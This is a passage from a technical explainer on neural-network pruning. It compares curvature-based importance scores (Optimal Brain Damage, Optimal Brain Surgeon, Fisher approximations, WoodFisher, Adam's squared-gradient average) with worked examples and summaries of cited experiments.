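In the example, each diagonal entry of the inverse is 1/0.19, or about 5.26, so the score is 1/10.53 = 0.095, as before. If the Hessian's off-diagonal entries are all zero, [H⁻¹]_qq is 1/h and the score becomes ½hw². Otherwise, for a Hessian with only positive eigenvalues, the score can be lower than the diagonal score but never higher, because the best adjustment of the other weights can't be worse than leaving them unchanged, which gives the diagonal score.

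The method deletes the weight with the lowest score, updates all the others, and recomputes the inverse. It stops when the next deletion would raise the error too much. Hassibi and Stork build the inverse in one pass through the training examples, which takes work proportional to the number of examples times the square of the number of weights. This is practical for thousands of weights, but not for millions without further approximation.

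Hassibi and Stork's smallest test was a nine-weight network trained on XOR, the rule that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each picked a different weight to delete. After the deletions by magnitude and by Optimal Brain Damage, further training never brought the error back to zero. The network updated by Optimal Brain Surgeon had zero error without retraining. When they trained the network from other starting values, the simpler methods sometimes found the right weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon found it every time. A network this small has almost no spare capacity, so a single wrong deletion is much more damaging than in a large one.

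Hassibi and Stork next tested Optimal Brain Surgeon on the MONK's problems, three benchmark tasks in which a logical rule determines the right answer. They started with networks that another group had trained with weight decay and cut the weights from 58 to 14, from 39 to 15 and from 39 to 4, with the same accuracy on training and test data. They also pruned a network for NETtalk, a task of turning written English into speech sounds, from 5,546 weights to 1,560, retraining it once along the way. Its test error fell from 5,259 to 4,701.

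Hassibi and Stork found that many off-diagonal entries of the Hessian were about as large as the diagonal ones in every problem they studied. They gave this as the reason Optimal Brain Damage often deletes the wrong weight.

*Optimal Brain Surgeon*, a follow-up paper by Hassibi, Stork and colleagues, compared the method of that name with Optimal Brain Damage on a noisy classification task, using a 64-weight network. The researchers retrained the network after each deletion by Optimal Brain Damage, but not after deletions by Optimal Brain Surgeon. With Optimal Brain Surgeon, the test error fell steadily until 22 weights were gone. With Optimal Brain Damage, it moved erratically and tended to rise. A 65-weight network that controlled the voltage in a photocopier had an error of 0.0124 before pruning. With 34 weights left, the error was 0.012 after Optimal Brain Surgeon and 0.023 after Optimal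 Brain Damage.

These comparisons don't isolate the quality of the scores, because some of the difference in test error may come from the repeated retraining rather than from the choice of which weights to remove. Hassibi and colleagues suspect that this retraining made the network fit the noise in its training data again.

### Large removals

Like the slope, curvature describes the loss only near the current weights, and it can change a lot as a weight moves to zero. Suppose a classifier chooses between two answers and, on some input, its score for the right answer exceeds its score for the wrong one by a weight w. With cross-entropy, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ʷ). At w = 6 the classifier is almost certain of the right answer, and the curvature is about 0.0025, which gives a diagonal score of 0.044. Adding the slope term raises the estimate to 0.059. Setting w to zero makes the two answers equally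 likely and raises the loss by 0.69, nearly twelve times the estimate. The estimate is too low because the curvature grows about a hundredfold, to 0.25, as w falls to zero.

Adding more terms to the Taylor expansion improves the estimate only within a certain distance, called the radius of convergence. In *A Prior of Saliency Based Pruning Algorithms*, Sporring (1997) points out that the estimate makes sense only if a removal stays within that distance, and that pruning papers generally ignore this. He concludes that Optimal Brain Damage uses poor estimates when weights are large.

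Deleting many weights at once can change the parameters by a large amount, even if each weight is small. In the 64-weight network, Optimal Brain Surgeon began to perform poorly after 24 deletions, and Hassibi and colleagues suggest that the quadratic approximation was no longer accurate by then.

One remedy is to prune in many small rounds and recompute the scores each time. Laurent and colleagues used up to 140 rounds, compared with about six in earlier work, and found that more rounds greatly reduced the change in loss. They also tried adding a penalty of ½λw² to each score. For the diagonal curvature score, this adds λ to every curvature, since ½hw² + ½λw² = ½(h + λ)w². The penalty discourages the deletion of large weights, which would move the parameters furthest from their trained values. It helped most on the larger image networks. If λ is much larger than the curvatures, the weights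 are ranked essentially by magnitude.

### Negative curvature

The diagonal entries of the Hessian can be negative except at a minimum of the loss. When a weight's entry is negative, the diagonal score predicts that deleting the weight will lower the loss, so the weight ranks among the first to be deleted.

Suppose the input to a tanh unit, which squashes its input to a value between −1 and 1, is a weight w = 2. The target output is 0.8, and the loss is half the squared error. The unit outputs 0.964, so the loss is 0.013. The curvature is −0.017 and the diagonal score is −0.035, but setting w to zero makes the output zero and raises the loss to 0.32.

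A common fix is the Gauss-Newton approximation, which leaves out the part of the Hessian that comes from curvature in the network's output. For the usual losses, the remaining part cannot give a negative score. Le Cun and colleagues mention this option, and Laurent and colleagues note that Optimal Brain Damage uses it in practice. For the tanh unit, it changes the score from −0.035 to 0.010, which has the right sign but is still thirty times too low.

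The diagonal can also miss negative curvature. For example, a network might multiply two weights, u and v, with a target of 1 and half the squared error as the loss. At u = v = 0.5, both diagonal entries are 0.25, but the interaction term is −0.5, so the curvature along the direction that raises both weights equally is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. In plain ReLU networks, the output also changes linearly with any single weight until some unit switches on or off. With the usual losses, the diagonal entries therefore cannot be negative, and any negative curvature comes from interactions between weights.

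Trained networks have some negative curvature, and *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) notes that small negative eigenvalues appear even when the training loss is small. In its test on a 6,220-parameter network trained on 500 images of digits, the sum of the negative eigenvalues grew in proportion to the training loss. A network that stops training at a higher loss may therefore be further from satisfying the assumptions of Optimal Brain Damage.

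Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019), in *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, measured how far the quadratic approximation holds along directions of positive and negative curvature. They trained an image network with 3.3 million parameters and moved its weights along individual eigenvectors. The approximation stayed acceptable even for large steps along the direction of greatest positive curvature, but along the direction of most negative curvature it was reasonable only for small steps and then quickly failed. Over longer distances, the loss always curved upwards more than the approximation did, especially in the negative directions, where they suggest the third derivative may be necessary. They studied one network on simple data, mainly during training, so their results are only indirect evidence about pruning a finished model.

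### Training that stopped early

Dropping the gradient term biases the diagonal score whenever training ends before the minimum. Suppose the loss has curvature 2 along one weight and is lowest when that weight is 1, but training stops at 0.5, where the gradient is −1. The diagonal score is ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25, but removing the weight raises the loss by 0.75.

Tresp, Neuneier and Zimmermann, in *Early Brain Damage*, go a step further and ask what the weight would be worth if training had continued. They add three terms:

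½hw² − gw + g²/(2h)

In the example, the three terms are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their sum, 1, is the diagonal score the weight would have at its minimum, ½ × 2 × 1². The last term is the loss that further training of this weight would remove. For a weight deleted in an earlier round, this term estimates how much the loss would fall if the weight were restored.

If a weight has passed its minimum, the diagonal score is too high, as it was for weight b in the earlier example of a reversed ranking. But weights usually start small and grow, so early stopping more often makes the score too low. Early stopping distorts the ranking most when some weights are much closer to their minimum than others.

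The correction made only a small difference in practice. Tresp and colleagues trained networks with up to ten hidden units on three small datasets, stopped early, deleted half the weights and retrained. The table gives the test error after retraining as a percentage of the error before pruning.

| Score | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Boston housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature term only | 96.5 | 101.7 | 99.7 |
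| Curvature and slope terms | 97.3 | 102.0 | 95.4 |
| All three terms | 95.9 | 101.4 | 94.6 |

The full formula was best each time, but by less than one percentage point on two of the datasets. On those two, adding only the slope term did slightly worse than leaving it out, although adding it should give the best estimate of the immediate damage. Every network was retrained after the deletions, so the experiment did not measure immediate damage. Tresp and colleagues concluded that the uncorrected ranking is also reasonable.

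Hassibi and Stork dealt with the problem differently, by treating the network's current outputs as the right answers. The network is already at a minimum when measured against those answers, so the slope is zero however training ended. They argued that pruning should remove the weights that fit noise, and that going back to the original answers would bring the noise back. In the follow-up paper, the team stopped training the 64-weight network at its lowest test error, well short of the minimum of its training loss. Removing weights with Optimal Brain Surgeon then lowered the test error further, until 17 weights were gone.

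### Directions with almost no curvature

Most of the Hessian's eigenvalues in a trained network are close to zero. Sagun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, found a large cluster around zero, whose size depended on the network's design, and a few much larger values that depended on the data. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) argues that we should expect such a cluster in practical applications.

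Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, trace the cluster of near-zero eigenvalues to weight changes that cancel out. In a two-layer network with no ReLU between the layers, rotating the first layer's output and reversing the rotation in the second layer changes the weights but not the network's output, so the curvature along that direction is zero at a minimum. Adding ReLU units stops most of these changes from cancelling exactly, but the curvature stays small. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number still cancels exactly.

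A test of this theory used a network with 410,880 parameters, trained to classify small photographs after its inputs were rescaled so that 100 directions carried most of the variation. The theory predicted only 900 directions of high curvature, about 0.2 per cent of the total. The 5,000 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues covered 95 per cent of the predicted set, so nearly all the other directions must be almost flat. The network was simple and classified only 53 per cent of test images correctly, and the boundary between high-curvature and flat directions was less sharp when the inputs kept their original scale.

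Flat directions don't imply that most individual weights are useless, because a flat direction usually mixes many weights. For example, the earlier network that adds u and v has a completely flat direction, but removing either weight raises the loss.

Flat directions are a particular problem for Optimal Brain Surgeon because it uses the inverse of the Hessian. An eigenvalue of 0.0001 becomes 10,000 in the inverse, and a Hessian with an eigenvalue of zero has no inverse. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, lists an invertible Hessian among the method's assumptions, along with a small change in the weights and a Hessian that stays constant over that change. Where a direction is nearly flat, the formula may move the surviving weights a long way with almost no predicted increase in loss, which can take them out of the region where the prediction holds. Hassibi and Stork add a small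 constant, between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, to every eigenvalue. This makes the Hessian invertible and penalises very long moves.

Knowing only the flattest directions of the Hessian isn't enough to prune well. Hassibi and colleagues tried a faster version of Optimal Brain Surgeon that used five of these directions and ignored the rest. On the three MONK's problems, it left 28, 27 and 11 weights, while the full method left 14, 16 and 4 in the same test.

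When the curvature at a minimum is zero, the higher derivatives determine how much removing a weight raises the loss. If the loss is (w − 1)⁴, the slope and curvature are both zero at the minimum, w = 1, so the diagonal score is zero too. Setting w to zero still raises the loss by 1. A weight that has no effect on the output also gets a score of zero, and the first two derivatives can't distinguish it from w.

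### When curvature and magnitude disagree

If every weight has the same curvature h, the score ½hw² ranks weights in the same order as magnitude does. *Exploring Weight Importance and Hessian Bias in Model Pruning* (Li, Sattar and colleagues, 2020) analyzes the case where curvatures differ, starting with linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the input features.

Changing a height feature from metres to centimetres multiplies it by 100, so its best weight becomes 100 times smaller and the curvature for that weight 10,000 times larger. The diagonal curvature score and the true increase in loss from removing the weight stay the same, but the weight looks much less important by magnitude. Li and colleagues prove this for linear models with at least as many training examples as weights. If the features are also uncorrelated, the diagonal curvature score equals the increase in loss exactly.

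With more weights than examples, many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, and the scale of the features affects which of them training finds. For example, a model might have output a + 3b, a target output of 1, a loss of half the squared error, and both weights starting at zero. The curvatures are then 1 for a and 9 for b. The gradient of b is always three times the gradient of a, so plain gradient descent ends at a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, where b contributes 0.9 of the output and a contributes 0.1. Setting b back to zero raises the loss to 81 per cent of its starting value, compared with 1 per cent for a.

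Li and colleagues' theorem, "Larger Hessian Wins More", extends this to groups of weights, such as layers. A group's κ is its largest curvature divided by a measure of how steep the loss is along all the groups together. After training has brought the loss to zero, resetting the group to its starting values can restore at most a fraction 8κ² of the starting loss. In the example, κ is 1/10 for a, so the limit is 8 per cent, and the true figure is 1 per cent. When κ is above about 0.35, the limit exceeds 100 per cent and is uninformative.

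The scale of the features affects both what a model learns and the size of its trained weights. Li and colleagues simulated a linear model with 1,000 weights and 600 training examples. Making the features for the most important tenth of the weights five times larger improved pruning by the curvature score at every level, because training then relied more on those features. Pruning by magnitude failed badly when only a few weights remained, because the important weights were now small.

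When they halved those features instead, both scores did worse than before, and curvature did worse than magnitude. Training had made the model rely too much on the other, less useful features. The curvature score depends on how much the trained model uses a weight, so it also favoured the less useful features. The important weights were larger than before relative to how much the model used them, which gave magnitude an advantage.

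The team then trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on images of digits. They scaled one layer's starting weights up and the other's down without changing the network's function. The layer with smaller weights, and so larger curvature, contributed more of what the network learned. They measured each layer's contribution by resetting it to its starting weights, because setting a whole layer to zero blocks all output. The overall size of each layer's weights hardly changed during training, so magnitude pruning, which ranked the weights of both layers together, cut the layer with smaller weights more heavily and sometimes removed it completely. Pruning by the curvature score kept a stable share of weights in each layer, and accuracy after retraining was also stable.

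Magnitude was competitive only with the usual starting values, which give the two layers weights of similar size. This may partly explain why magnitude works well in practice. The theorem fits very wide networks best, because it assumes each layer can fit the training data almost by itself. It is less certain how well the theorem describes a deep network whose layers depend on one another.

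## Estimating curvature from gradients

The Hessian of a language model with 7 billion parameters has 7 billion × 7 billion, or 4.9 × 10¹⁹, entries. At two bytes each, they would fill 98 million terabytes, while the weights fill 14 gigabytes. The Hessian is symmetric, so storing each interaction once is enough, but that only halves the total. *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (2026), which proposes a way to compress the matrix, notes that the full version is infeasible even for moderately sized networks.

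The diagonal has only 7 billion entries, as many as the gradient, but ordinary training doesn't compute it. Researchers working with large networks therefore estimate curvature from gradients, which training software already computes efficiently.

### Hessian-vector products

Comparing the gradient at two nearby points reveals the curvature between them. Move the weights w a small distance ε along a direction z, then the same distance the opposite way, and compute the gradient at each point. Then

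Hz ≈ (gradient at w + εz − gradient at w − εz) / 2ε

The result is the Hessian-vector product, a vector the same length as the gradient. It gives the rate at which each entry of the gradient changes as the weights move along z, and computing it doesn't require constructing H.

The earlier network adds its weights u and v and has a target of 2, so the slope of its loss with respect to each weight is 2(u + v − 2). At u = v = 1, raising u by 0.01 makes both slopes 0.02, and lowering it by 0.01 makes both −0.02. Dividing the change in each slope, 0.04, by the 0.02 distance between the two values of u gives (2, 2), the first column of the Hessian.

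The step must be short enough that the curvature barely changes along it, but long enough that the difference between the gradients is much larger than the rounding errors. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) tested several step sizes on a language model with 160 million parameters. Steps between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ revealed a few large eigenvalues well separated from the rest. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², the eigenvalues looked like those of a random matrix. Software can also compute the product without a finite step, by differentiating the gradient along z.

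Each Hessian-vector product requires two gradient computations. Granziol and Juarev needed 9.4 seconds per product for a 32-billion-parameter model on eight processors. At that speed, computing the model's whole Hessian one column at a time would take about 9,500 years, but a few products are enough to estimate its largest and smallest eigenvalues. When Granziol and Juarev ran ten steps of this kind of estimate on OpenAI's open 120-billion-parameter model, they found very large negative eigenvalues. The model was therefore not at a minimum on the test text, contrary to what Optimal Brain Damage assumes.

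### Hutchinson's estimate

Random directions make it possible to estimate the trace of the Hessian from a few products. Let each entry of z be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The number zᵀHz is the sum of H_ij z_i z_j over all pairs of weights. For a diagonal entry, z_i² is always 1. For an off-diagonal entry, z_i z_j is +1 as often as −1, so its contribution averages to zero. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) states the result as

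trace of H = average of zᵀHz

To estimate the diagonal entries separately, one multiplies each entry of Hz by the matching entry of z and averages over many random vectors.

For the network that adds its weights, z = (1, 1) gives Hz = (4, 4), so the estimates are 8 for the trace and 4 for each diagonal entry. With z = (1, −1), all the estimates are zero. The two remaining vectors repeat these results. The averages over all four vectors are correct, at 4 for the trace and 2 for each diagonal entry, although no single vector gives these values.

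The trace is much easier to estimate than the curvature of one weight. Suppose a layer has a million weights, each with curvature 1 and an interaction of 0.01 with every other weight. One random vector estimates the trace with a typical error of 1.4 per cent. For the curvature of one weight, the typical error is 10, ten times the true value, and averaging 100 vectors only reduces it to 1. Hutchinson's estimate therefore suits methods that need one number per layer better than methods that rank individual weights.

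### The Gauss-Newton matrix

The weights determine the network's output, and the loss compares that output with the right answer. Curvature can arise at either stage. For a single weight with output f, target y and loss ½(f − y)², the curvature is

h = (f′)² + (f − y)f″

where f′ is the slope of the output with respect to the weight and f″ is the output's own curvature. The Gauss-Newton approximation keeps the first part and drops the second.

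The tanh unit from the discussion of negative curvature had an output slope of 0.071, so the first part, the slope squared, is 0.005. The second part is the unit's error of 0.164 times its output curvature of −0.136, which is −0.022. The two parts add up to the curvature of −0.017.

The dropped part is proportional to the error. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the size of this part by the remaining errors, so it vanishes if the model fits every example perfectly. The approximation is therefore most accurate for networks trained to a very low loss.

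The generalized Gauss-Newton matrix is JᵀCJ, averaged over the examples, where J contains the slope of each output with respect to each weight and C is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. For squared error and cross-entropy, C has no negative eigenvalues, so the Gauss-Newton matrix has none either. Computing J directly takes one backward pass per output, and a language model has an output for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary.

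### Fisher information

For squared error and cross-entropy, the Fisher information matrix equals the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, as Kunstner and colleagues show, following earlier work. Computing the Fisher doesn't require J. For each example, one draws a label at random from the model's predicted probabilities, then computes the gradient as if that label were correct. Each diagonal entry of the Fisher is the average squared gradient for one weight, and each off-diagonal entry is the average product of two weights' gradients.

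Consider a model with a single weight w, which is also its score for "yes" over "no", and suppose it gives "yes" a probability of p = 0.9. The gradient of the cross-entropy is p − 1 = −0.1 if the label is "yes" and p = 0.9 if it is "no". Drawing "yes" nine times out of ten gives a mean square of

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09

The curvature of the loss is p(1 − p), which is also 0.09.

The empirical Fisher uses the labels in the data instead. If nine tenths of the examples are labelled "yes", the empirical Fisher is also 0.09. If all of them are, it is 0.01, a ninth of the curvature. If training continues until p = 0.999, the curvature falls to about 0.001 and the empirical Fisher to 0.000001. Both shrink as the model becomes confident and correct, but the empirical Fisher shrinks much faster.

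Sampling one label per example from the model gives an unbiased estimate of the Fisher and takes about as much computation as the empirical Fisher. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025), a tutorial on curvature methods, attributes the empirical Fisher's popularity to its computational advantages. Kunstner and colleagues suspect that the real reason is a lack of convenient software for the alternative.

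The names are also inconsistent. Many machine-learning papers call the version with the data's labels "the Fisher". Statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for the version with the model's labels, because its inputs are still a sample of data. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness* follows the statisticians' usage, so two papers that both report an "empirical Fisher" may have computed different quantities.

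### Averaging before or after squaring

If a weight's gradients on four examples are +3, −3, +3 and −3, their average is zero, but the average of their squares is 9.

A weight's average gradient is the slope of the loss over the whole dataset. If it is zero, a tiny change in the weight would leave the total loss almost unchanged. The average squared gradient measures how strongly the losses on individual examples depend on the weight, even when their slopes cancel in the average. It is the weight's entry on the diagonal of the empirical Fisher, and pruning methods use it as an estimate of curvature. If a weight has no effect on any example, both averages are zero.

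The same distinction holds for a layer or a whole network. The norm of the averaged gradient is zero at any minimum, but the trace of the empirical Fisher, which is the sum over parameters of the mean squared per-example gradient, is zero only if every example's gradient is zero.

Gelberg, Eitan and colleagues (2025), in *GradMetaNet*, prove that some pruning scores can't be reconstructed from the average gradient alone. They also trained networks to take gradients from 128 inputs and predict the Fisher diagonals of small, untrained models, as computed from 1,024 inputs. Their two designs, which received all 128 gradients separately, beat networks that received only the average. The better design also improved by 26 per cent on averaging the 128 squared gradients.

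Training usually works with neither single examples nor the whole dataset. It averages the gradient over a batch. If a batch contains B examples chosen at random, the expected square of its gradient for one weight is

μ² + σ²/B

where μ is the average gradient over all the data and σ² is the variance of the gradient from one example to the next. The formula combines two standard facts: the mean square of any quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, and averaging B independent examples divides the variance by B.

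The table applies it to the weight with gradients of ±3 and to a second weight whose gradient is 0.5 on every example.

| Batch size | Expected square, gradients of ±3 | Expected square, gradients all 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.25 |
| 36 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 256 | 0.035 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.0009 | 0.25 |

The first weight scores 36 times higher than the second with single examples but seven times lower with batches of 256, even if the model, data and code are identical. A paper that scores weights by "squared gradients" therefore roughly measures curvature if its batches are small and the network has converged, and slope if its batches are large or training stopped early. The score shifts from curvature to slope at a batch size of about σ²/μ², which differs from weight to weight.

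### A first-order score that measures curvature

In their 2019 paper, Molchanov and colleagues score a weight by the square of gradient times weight. They compute the gradient for each batch, square the product, and average the results over many batches. If the weight barely changes in the meantime, the average is the squared weight times the average squared batch gradient. At a minimum μ is zero, which leaves

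w²σ²/B

With the empirical Fisher in place of the Hessian, Optimal Brain Damage's diagonal curvature score is ½σ²w². This differs from the first-order score only by a constant factor, so the two scores rank the weights in the same order.

Molchanov and colleagues make this connection for whole feature maps. They multiply each map by a gate fixed at 1, much like Mozer and Smolensky's α, and show that at convergence their score is the variance of the gate's gradient. They identify this variance with the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Because they compute it with the data's labels, it is the empirical Fisher.

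The equivalence depends on squaring before averaging over batches, and on how far training has converged. Molchanov and colleagues used batches of 256 images for ImageNet. With batches of that size, the slope contributes more to their score than the variance does when μ exceeds a sixteenth of σ. For a network that hasn't fully converged, the score probably mixes slope and curvature in proportions that vary between weights.

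### Where the empirical Fisher departs from curvature

The gradients of ±3 could come from a model that predicts the same number w for every example, with a loss of ½(w − y)². Its prediction misses each target by 3, so the empirical Fisher is 9, but the curvature is 1. If the prediction missed each target by 0.1, the empirical Fisher would fall to 0.01 and the curvature would still be 1.

For squared error, the Fisher averages the squared slope of the output, (f′)², over the examples. The empirical Fisher multiplies each term by the example's squared error before averaging, so it approaches zero as the model fits the data better, while the Fisher approaches the Hessian. Kunstner and colleagues base their objection to the empirical Fisher on this behaviour.

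Kunstner and colleagues argue that the empirical Fisher matches the true one near a minimum, as its defenders often claim, only if the model can represent the process that generated the data and there is enough data to find the right parameters. The second condition is unlikely to hold for large networks, because they can fit their training examples almost perfectly. Good accuracy does not guarantee a match either. In a test with simple two-class models, the empirical Fisher matched the true one in a case with 73 per cent accuracy but was badly wrong in cases with 85 per cent or more.

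Most of their experiments concern training, where an algorithm divides the gradient by a curvature estimate to choose its next step. On one housing dataset, steps computed with the empirical Fisher sometimes pointed in almost the opposite direction to those computed with the true Fisher. Pruning is less demanding because it only requires ranking the weights, and multiplying every curvature estimate by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking.

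But the errors usually differ between examples, which can reverse the ranking. Suppose a linear model has two weights, a and b, both equal to 1. Of 100 examples, 98 use only a, and the model's predictions are 0.01 too high for half of them and 0.01 too low for the other half. The other two examples use only b, and the predictions are 1 too high for one and 1 too low for the other. Both weights are at values that minimize the loss.

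| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Curvature | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Empirical Fisher | 0.000098 | 0.02 |
| True removal cost | 0.49 | 0.01 |

Removing parameter a raises the loss 49 times as much as removing b, but the empirical Fisher is about 200 times larger for b. The two badly fitted examples dominate it, just as the one exceptional input dominated Mozer and Smolensky's estimate. Drawing labels from the model's predictions avoids the problem, because the calculation then doesn't use the model's actual errors.

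Kunstner and colleagues don't dispute that methods based on the empirical Fisher often work. They suggest that the empirical Fisher helps training by showing which gradients are noisy, and so where to take smaller steps. This explanation doesn't apply to pruning, which takes no such steps.

### Measured agreement with the Hessian

Singh and Alistarh answer the objection with experiments in *WoodFisher*, a pruning method that uses the empirical Fisher. In their networks, the gradients of individual examples did not vanish after training, so the empirical Fisher did not collapse to zero. They also plotted the Hessian and the empirical Fisher for small image classifiers, computing both from 100 examples. The two showed similar patterns even after a single pass through the training data, and differed mainly in scale.

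This supports using the empirical Fisher to rank weights, at least within a layer of a small network. But the pictures can look similar even if individual weights rank differently, and gradients that don't vanish may still come mostly from a minority of examples that the network fits badly.

Rakshit, Kalkura and colleagues (2026), in *Spike-Aware Gradient-Based Mixed-Precision Quantization of Spiking Neural Networks for Vision Applications*, compared the diagonals of the Hessian and the empirical Fisher layer by layer in a spiking version of the image classifier ResNet-18. Units in a spiking network send discrete pulses over a series of time steps. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of values follow a straight line, was 0.90, and Spearman's rank correlation was 0.89.

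The absolute sizes differed widely, with the Fisher values generally much smaller. No single scaling factor could correct this, because the best factor varied considerably from layer to layer and some layers still had a large discrepancy after rescaling.

These results are encouraging for methods that only need to rank layers. Rakshit and colleagues use the Fisher to decide how precisely to store each layer of a network. On a larger spiking network, ResNet-34, their procedure took 13 seconds, while one based on Hutchinson's estimate took more than 22 minutes. The difference is larger than it would be for ordinary networks, because each Hessian-vector product in a spiking network has to cover all the time steps.

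The evidence is weaker for pruning single weights. A correlation across the layers of one network doesn't establish whether the weights within a layer are in the right order. The ratio of the Fisher to the Hessian also varies between layers, which is a problem for any method that ranks the weights of all layers in one list. If the Fisher is a tenth of the Hessian in one layer and a hundredth in another, such a method will remove too many weights from the second. Networks that use pulses are also trained with a smooth substitute, because a pulse has no useful derivative, and this may affect how well the result carries over to ordinary networks.

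### WoodFisher's inverse

Optimal Brain Surgeon needs the inverse of the Hessian, and inverting a table directly takes work proportional to the cube of the number of weights. Singh and Alistarh avoid this by building up the inverse of the empirical Fisher one gradient at a time. They start from a table with a small number λ in each diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere, whose inverse simply has 1/λ on the diagonal. Each example then adds its gradient's outer product, ggᵀ/N, where N is the number of examples. If A is the current inverse, a standard formula gives the new one as

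A − (Ag)(Ag)ᵀ / (N + gᵀAg)

For two weights with λ = 1 and a single example with gradient (1, 1), the table becomes

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| First weight | 2 | 1 |
| Second weight | 1 | 2 |

Here Ag is (1, 1) and gᵀAg is 2, so the formula subtracts 1/3 from every entry of the starting inverse. This gives the correct new inverse, with 2/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere. The off-diagonal entries record an interaction between the weights after only one example.

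Hassibi and Stork built their inverse the same way, as Singh and Alistarh acknowledge, but WoodFisher makes the method work for modern networks. It needs only 100 to 400 examples, though the computation still grows with the square of the number of weights. For large networks, Singh and Alistarh therefore divide the weights into blocks and ignore interactions between blocks, which makes the computation proportional to the number of weights. With blocks of 1,000 weights, the inverse for a network of 23 million weights has 23 billion entries instead of more than 500 trillion.

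One test of the estimate moved the weights of a 20-layer image network, one layer at a time, towards the values they would have after half of that layer's weights were pruned. In each of the three layers tested, the predicted loss closely followed the actual loss. This is a more direct test than comparing pictures, but it covers only one small network and one level of sparsity.

K-FAC is another approximation of the Fisher. For one example, the gradient of a weight is the input to that weight times the slope of the loss at the unit it feeds. Each entry of a layer's Fisher averages the product of two such gradients, and so of two inputs and two slopes. K-FAC averages the product of the inputs and the product of the slopes separately, then multiplies the two averages. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and a Fisher with a trillion entries, but K-FAC stores only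 two tables of a million entries each. It ignores any relation between the inputs and the slopes, which Singh and Alistarh describe as a significant approximation.

Neither approach usually records interactions between layers. Granziol and Juarev measured the size of this omission in a language model with 600 million parameters. They computed Hessian-vector products for random directions, once with the full Hessian and once with only the interactions inside each of the model's 28 layers. The discarded part was on average 94 per cent as long as the full product. The cosine similarity between the two products was 0.31, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained further on code, the similarity was close to zero.

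The random directions changed every layer at once, so many weak interactions between layers could add up. The same could happen when pruning a whole model. A curvature estimate that leaves out these interactions may then mispredict the total damage, even if it works well for pruning each layer separately, which doesn't involve them.

### Adam's running average

Many training runs already compute something close to the diagonal of the empirical Fisher. Adam, the algorithm from which AdamW derives, keeps a running average of each parameter's squared batch gradient. After each step,

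new average = 0.999 × old average + 0.001 × (batch gradient)²

About 63 per cent of the average comes from the latest 1,000 steps. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this average could replace the empirical Fisher in methods that require an estimate of which parameters matter.

The running average differs from the empirical Fisher because it includes gradients from earlier values of the weights and squares each gradient after averaging over the batch. Near a minimum, the formula for batches implies that the running average is smaller than the empirical Fisher by a factor of about B, the batch size. Further from a minimum, the slope of the loss also contributes to the running average.

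Li and colleagues defend squaring after averaging with a result about the true Fisher. If the labels are drawn from the model's predictions, each example's gradient has an expected value of zero. In the square of the sum over independent examples, the products of different examples' gradients then average to zero, leaving only the individual squares, so squaring before or after adding gives the same result on average. The results can differ greatly when the labels come from the data. For example, if the gradients are +3, −3, +3 and −3, the square of the sum is 0 and the sum of the squares is 36. Li and colleagues accept this and treat the two versions as different biased estimates of the same Fisher.

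Li and colleagues tested six uses of the Fisher, including pruning, merging several models into one, and learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. Adam's average performed about as well as the empirical Fisher overall. It was slightly worse for pruning and considerably better for one kind of merging, though they attribute the better merging result to instability in merging.

The experiments on forgetting penalized changes to parameters with a high Fisher value. The absolute size of the Fisher estimate matters here because it sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on two sequences of image-recognition tasks.

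| Estimate | Photographs | Digits with shuffled pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical Fisher | 75.96 | 94.55 |
| Adam's average, rescaled | 75.30 | 94.47 |
| Adam's average, not rescaled | 61.53 | 92.05 |
| Adam's average over fewer steps | 72.80 | 93.37 |
| Square of the summed gradients after training | 75.38 | 95.59 |

Rescaling made the largest difference on the photographs. Shortening the memory from 0.999 to 0.95 reduced accuracy. Pruning a fixed share of the weights needs no rescaling.

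The results show that Adam's running average of squared gradients can replace the empirical Fisher, but not that either one measures curvature well. Li and colleagues did not compare the estimates with the Hessian. In the pruning test, their only baseline that didn't use a Fisher was removing parameters at random, which almost any sensible score should beat.

Loading Adam's average took less than a second, while computing the empirical Fisher took between 2.5 seconds and 14 hours, depending on the experiment. But developers who publish a model's weights rarely publish the optimizer's averages, so other researchers often have to train the model further to obtain them. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this when they prune large language models, using Adam's average as the curvature in the diagonal curvature score.

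## Experiments that compare the scores with the measured effect of removal

The most direct way to test an importance score is to remove parts of a trained network, leave the other weights alone, and check whether the loss changes as the score predicted. Some researchers remove one unit at a time and compare the units' ranking by score with their ranking by how much removing each one increases the loss. Others delete a large share of the network and compare the final losses. A score can do well on one test and badly on the other.

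### Gates and the greedy oracle

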